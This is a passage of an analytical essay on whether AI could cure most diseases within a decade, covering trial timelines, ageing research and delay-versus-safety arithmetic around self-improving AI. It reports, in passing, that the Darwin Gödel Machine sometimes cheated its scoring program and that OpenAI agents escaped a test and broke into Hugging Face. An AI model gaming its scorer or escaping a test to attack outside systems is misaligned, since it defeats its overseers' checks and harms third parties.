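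The reader accepted that a full simulation is infeasible and expected an AI to use simpler models of the larger parts, as weather forecasters do. That is more plausible, but forecasters know the physical laws that govern air and water and can check each forecast the next day. The essay's author doubts that biology has equivalent laws. A simplified model of the liver would therefore need many measurements from real livers before anyone could trust it.

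Jeff Leiden of Vertex accepts that AI is useful, even though his company's tests of AI firms were disappointing. Newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* reports that he sees it as a scientist's co-pilot and denies only that it can find drugs by itself. Amodei also describes AI working with people, so the two men disagree less about AI's role than about how much it would speed up the work.

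Current AI struggles to predict a drug's unintended effects on the body. Rawat, in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, quotes an estimate by the McKinsey consultant Alex Devereson that such effects cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages. If AI could rule out all the drugs that would fail for this reason before trials began, the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to the market would rise from 12.5 to about 14 per cent, based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. The gain is small because most drugs fail for other reasons, often because they do not work.

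### Faster experiments

Biologists could collect the missing data faster than they do now. McCarty examines which steps of a typical laboratory experiment could be quicker. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, partly because biologists have to wait for bacteria to multiply. Bacteria that grew twice as fast, perhaps because they had less DNA of their own to copy, would save a day or two, as would a method that needed no bacteria.

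Cheaper materials would let biologists run more experiments at once. The DNA for a protein with 1,000 building blocks is 3,000 letters long and costs about $300 at ten cents a letter. McCarty thinks another hundredfold fall in price, which would reduce that to $3, would be one of the best ways to speed up biology. Robots could then do more of the routine work, although he doubts they will soon. Even common experiments often give different results when biologists repeat them, and somebody has to find out why.

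He also wants better measurements. Most methods record the molecules in a cell at a single moment, so they can't show which change came first. In one new technique, engineered cells release copies of their RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes, so researchers can follow the same living cells over time. An AI could learn more about cause and effect from these records than from a much larger set of single-moment measurements.

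Most of these improvements would shorten only the part of development before trials. If every week of laboratory work took five days instead of seven, the four years before trials would shrink to just under three, and the 12-year total to just under 11. The better measurements could matter more than the time saved, because they might help an AI reject drugs that would otherwise fail in patients. McCarty does not discuss trials, but he warns that technology alone may not reach the people who need it. Some farmers in southern Asia could not get a flood-resistant rice because other farmers refused to trade with their caste.

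### Faster trials

Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, answered Amodei's November forecast by calling "randomized human proof" the "long pole in the tent", the part that determines how long everything takes (Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*). Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, was harsher. He said that AI can help treat cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, but that curing them all in ten years is impossible (Guzmán, *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*).

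Lauterbach is also an optimist. ExtremNews' *Lauterbach* reports that in January 2025 he predicted doctors would essentially be able to cure cancer and dementia, or at least make them rare, in 20 to 30 years, partly thanks to AI. His and Amodei's timelines therefore differ by one or two decades. Which of them is right depends largely on whether trials can go faster.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that testing and manufacturing can be sped up. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised Pfizer's in early December. But testing and manufacturing still took up nearly all of those 11 months, even in one of the fastest programmes in history.

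Several things made that speed possible. Scientists had studied related viruses for years and knew which protein to copy. Governments paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators read the results as they came in. The virus was also spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases of COVID-19 in under four months, 162 of them in the placebo group.

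Governments could provide money and faster reviews for other diseases, but they can't make people fall ill sooner. About 13 in every 100,000 Americans develop pancreatic cancer each year. If a trial of a vaccine to prevent it had 20,000 people at average risk in the placebo group, fewer than three of them would develop the disease each year, and recording 162 cases would take about 60 years. Researchers could shorten the trial by choosing people at high risk, and a trial of a treatment would enrol people who already had the disease.

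Trials can also end sooner if they measure an early sign of benefit, such as lower blood pressure or a smaller tumour, instead of survival. In the United States, drugs can get accelerated approval on such evidence. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that this saves about three years. In the illustrative 12-year case, that is almost as much as instant discovery would save.

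However, an early sign that a drug works can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. An AI might find better early signs in old medical records, but researchers would still have to check at least once that improving the sign helps patients. They could then use that sign to test later drugs that act in the same way.

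Choosing patients better can save even more. Suppose a cancer drug works in only one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit in a mixed group is a fifth as large, and the number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the average benefit. A trial that would need 200 of the right patients would therefore need about 5,000 mixed ones. The breast-cancer drug trastuzumab works only in some patients, and its makers tested it in women whose tumours carried the protein it attacks. AI could help identify such groups for other drugs. AstraZeneca has signed an agreement with the software company Oracle to simplify how it selects and enrols patients, Newmoney reports.

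Part of the delay is administrative, and AI can already reduce it. Anthropic's founders say in a letter to investors that Claude can cut the writing of trial reports from months to minutes, according to Constantin. If that saved three months after each of three phases, a drug would arrive nine months sooner. Better organisation can save more time. The British trial that showed the benefit of baricitinib tested several COVID-19 treatments against a shared comparison group and used records that hospitals already kept. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It was this quick because it counted deaths within 28 days.

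Narasimhan thinks the largest possible gain would come from regulators asking for fewer trials, which could greatly speed up development. He thinks they could do this if they became convinced that AI can predict how a drug will behave in people. But a sensible regulator would first want to see many correct predictions, each made before a trial and checked against its result. This trust would take years to build, even if the AI had been right from the start.

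### Ageing

Ageing is the hardest case because a treatment's effect on lifespan takes a lifetime to appear. Amodei's essay suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. Proving that a treatment achieves this would require a person who is now 75 to live another 75 years.

A trial could show a smaller benefit much sooner. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 20 per cent at every age. By a standard statistical formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting this. Among 10,000 people aged 75, roughly 350 die each year, so the trial would take about two years. Among 10,000 people aged 40, only about 20 die in the first year, so the trial would take around 15 years, even though the death rate doubles about every eight years.

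A trial could show fairly quickly that a drug helps old people. Researchers have proposed one, TAME, that would give the diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years. But some treatments may prevent damage without repairing it, so people would have to start taking them in middle age. Trials of those treatments could take decades, and more computing power would not shorten them.

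Animal experiments give faster answers, as the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out. The worms biologists use live about three weeks, and laboratory mice two to three years. In 2009, American researchers reported that rapamycin, a drug doctors give to transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice that were already old. Nobody yet knows whether it does the same for people. Nobody knows how well results in these animals predict results in people either, because no drug has yet lengthened human life by slowing ageing, so there are no human results to compare them with.

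Biologists have also built "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. When tested on blood that people gave decades ago, these clocks predict to some extent who died early. That doesn't prove that a drug that turns back the clock will lengthen life, just as calming an irregular heartbeat didn't prove that a heart drug would. An AI could probably use the same stored blood to design hundreds of better clocks quickly, but doctors would have to treat people and wait to see how many died before they knew which clocks to trust.

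## Is the medical promise a reason to build self-improving general systems?

The hope of curing most diseases is a good reason to build self-improving AI eventually, if people can make it safe, but a much weaker reason to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day, so any delay would mean the deaths of people AI might have saved. But even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people now alive, if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only some of the deaths, a smaller cut would be enough.

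### Clune's three reasons

Clune has worried about the risks for over a decade and co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* that called for more work on AI safety. He gives three reasons for building self-improving AI anyway: the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, somebody will build it in any case, and the same methods can make AI safer.

He doesn't give the numbers needed to support the claim about benefits. A good outcome can be more likely than a bad one and still not be worth the risk. If AI had a 60 per cent chance of curing all diseases and a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, most people would presumably want to wait for better odds.

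The claim that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway also weakens the argument from medical benefits. If the AI will exist whatever Clune does, the cures it produces will exist too. His own work could then only bring them sooner or make the AI safer, so the medical case for his work depends on how much it matters that the cures come sooner.

It is also not clear that the technology is inevitable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain if both held back, but neither wants to hold back alone. Each company keeps going because it expects the others to, so believing that the technology is inevitable helps to make it so. People have sometimes held back. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, for example, although the birth of Dolly the sheep in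 1996 made it look like a matter of time. But self-improving AI might give a country a commercial or military advantage, which a cloned child would not.

Even if self-improving general AI is inevitable, the date it arrives is not fixed. A careful company may build it more safely than its rivals would, but by competing with them it also gives them another reason to hurry.

Some evidence suggests that the same methods can make AI safer. Clune and his colleagues have built programs that search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and others in which one model invents tests of what another can do. Developers can then train the model not to fail in the same ways. But these methods work on ordinary models, so developers don't need a self-improving system to use them. The methods also find only the failures that the testing program can detect, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped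 to create, sometimes cheated its scoring program.

Better safety methods may also tempt developers to build sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) warns that spreading such methods may not always reduce the risk to humanity, because selfish actors will accept larger risks than humanity should. Suppose a company would refuse to launch a system with a 30 per cent chance of disaster but would accept 10 per cent. If a new method cut the risk to 10 per cent, the company would launch, and everyone would face a 10 per cent chance of disaster from a system that would otherwise not have been launched.

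### What a year's delay costs

A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes what medicine could lose if AI development slows down. The author expects that once AI can do research as well as human experts, medicine will have hundreds of millions of superhuman researchers and more than a thousand times today's effort. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years. The author's grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI may be their best chance of living much longer. The author still prefers to go slowly, because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome. One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, agreed.

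A simple calculation shows how much safety a year has to buy. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.67 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented a fraction f of those deaths. A year's delay then costs f × 55 million lives. If safety work during that year lowers the risk of killing everyone by r, it saves r × 8.2 billion lives on average. The delay pays for itself when

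r > 0.67% × f.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because AI cures nobody if the launch goes wrong anyway. If f is one half, for example, the delay leads to about 27 million deaths and is worth it if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

The next table gives the necessary fall in risk, in percentage points, for three ways of counting.

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent (f) | Counting lives now existing | Counting years of life | Counting future people too |
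|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The figures for years of life assume that a person saved from disease gains ten years, while a disaster would take 40 years from the average person. If AI also ended ageing, the two losses would be equal and the threshold would rise back to the first set of figures. The last column assumes that, if humanity survives, ten more people will be born for each person alive today.

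A value of f near 100 per cent is unlikely. The post mentions that five million children a year die before the age of five, but more than half of them die from causes that doctors can already prevent or treat cheaply. One reader asks why the companies that own the AI would do more for poor patients than companies do now. Slow trials, however, hardly change how much patients lose from a delay. If cures came eight years after superintelligence, building it a year later would still delay the cures by a year, and patients would lose a year of their benefit.

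The starting risk matters at least as much as f. If it is 20 per cent and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points, well above every figure in the table. If it is 1 per cent, the same work removes 0.1 percentage points, and someone who counts only present lives should wait only if f is below about 15 per cent.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, has made the fullest case for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the effects on people now alive.

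His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. The extreme result therefore depends on a cure for ageing, the treatment that would take longest to test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as a case for going ahead despite a "non-zero chance" of human extinction, which is a mild description of 97 per cent.

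Bostrom then considers the option of waiting. He assumes that each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, and calculates the delay that maximizes people's life expectancy.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
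| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work is very effective, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to wait longer, but waiting is also usually pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing.

Many of these delays are probably too short. In the model, everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so about 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year, almost four times the actual share. In Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile for roughly as long as a year's safety work lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die in that year, so a death rate that is too high shortens the delay. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, his death rate gives a delay of eight months, while the actual rate of 0.67 per cent gives more than 12 years. The right figure is somewhat lower than 12 years, because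 the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but it is still far more than eight months.

More elaborate versions of the model lead to different advice. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to test, so he would move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

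The best date also differs between people, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early one. About 15 per cent of 90-year-olds die within a year, compared with roughly 0.07 per cent of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If AI could prevent all these deaths, a 90-year-old who cared only about survival should accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk from AI by about 15 percentage points, while a cut of less than a tenth of a point would be enough for a 20-year-old.

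### Who counts and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he is exploring only one point of view, but Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish that one first. Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model maximises. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that few would answer 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

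Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether people alive today care much about later generations. One critic expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Defenders answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts behind. They also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. But in the same research, most people did find it uniquely bad when told to assume that the future would otherwise be very good, which is what people who promise an end to disease expect.

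*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should be judged much as people judge policies on housing or medicine, and that the possibility of extinction doesn't put it in a special moral category. Someone who agrees can ignore the last column of the table on delay, but a year's wait would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a percentage point.

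### Does medicine need such systems?

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposes that developers could get many of the benefits without most of the danger by building what he calls tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold would qualify, and so would the program that helps radiologists find breast cancers.

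Good tools would also reduce the harm from waiting, because f should include only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and tools would not. If superintelligence could prevent 60 per cent of deaths and tools 40 per cent, only the remaining 20 per cent would count against a year's delay. The fall in risk needed to justify that delay would then drop from 0.40 to 0.13 percentage points.

Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He calculates that if treatments slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer superintelligence and face no more risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates. But he doubts that AI short of AGI will deliver such treatments quickly, partly because clinical trials take time.

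Money could also go directly into medical research. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* estimates that redirecting the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now spent on pursuing superintelligence would increase funding for longevity research at least a hundredfold. That seems a better use of the money if the only aim is longer life. But investors fund AI because they expect to earn their money back from many industries, and few would move it to research on ageing. Results would also not grow in proportion to funding, since the new projects would need trials too.

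Defenders of general AI reply that specialised tools will miss the largest gains. These tools have found promising molecules faster, but there is little evidence that the resulting drugs work in more patients. To choose a better target, a researcher has to combine genetics, old trial results and experiments from several fields. A general system could do this, but AlphaFold can't. Specialised tools can also be dangerous. One reader of the Planned Obsolescence post warns that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language could threaten civilisation.

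The reply is a good argument for generality, but not for autonomous self-improvement. Google's co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin already propose experiments without improving themselves, and Drexler's collection of AI services would not need a single autonomous agent. Amodei's case in *Machines of Loving Grace* does not depend on an intelligence explosion either. Medicine could therefore probably get much of the benefit from general systems that people supervise. But companies might take years longer to build systems this capable if they did not let AI run the research.

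### What the people who make the promise say about pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, rather than for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

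A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training. He added that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself, Axios reports.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons for slowing down are that AI has begun to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack would have been far worse with more capable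 agents. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

His promise and his request are compatible. Even if AI could prevent every death, about 110 million people, or 1.3 per cent of everyone alive, would die because of a two-year delay. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, and a great reduction would presumably be larger than that.

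Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with other governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

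Amodei published a second part on 30 November, which describes the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve its successors. He calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might need only six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six waits would add 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

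Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A ten-year slowdown could lead to the deaths of up to about 7 per cent of the people now alive, so to justify it, those who count only present lives would have to expect it to cut the risk by about as much. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. If China refused any deal and kept racing, Lifland would also support resuming development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
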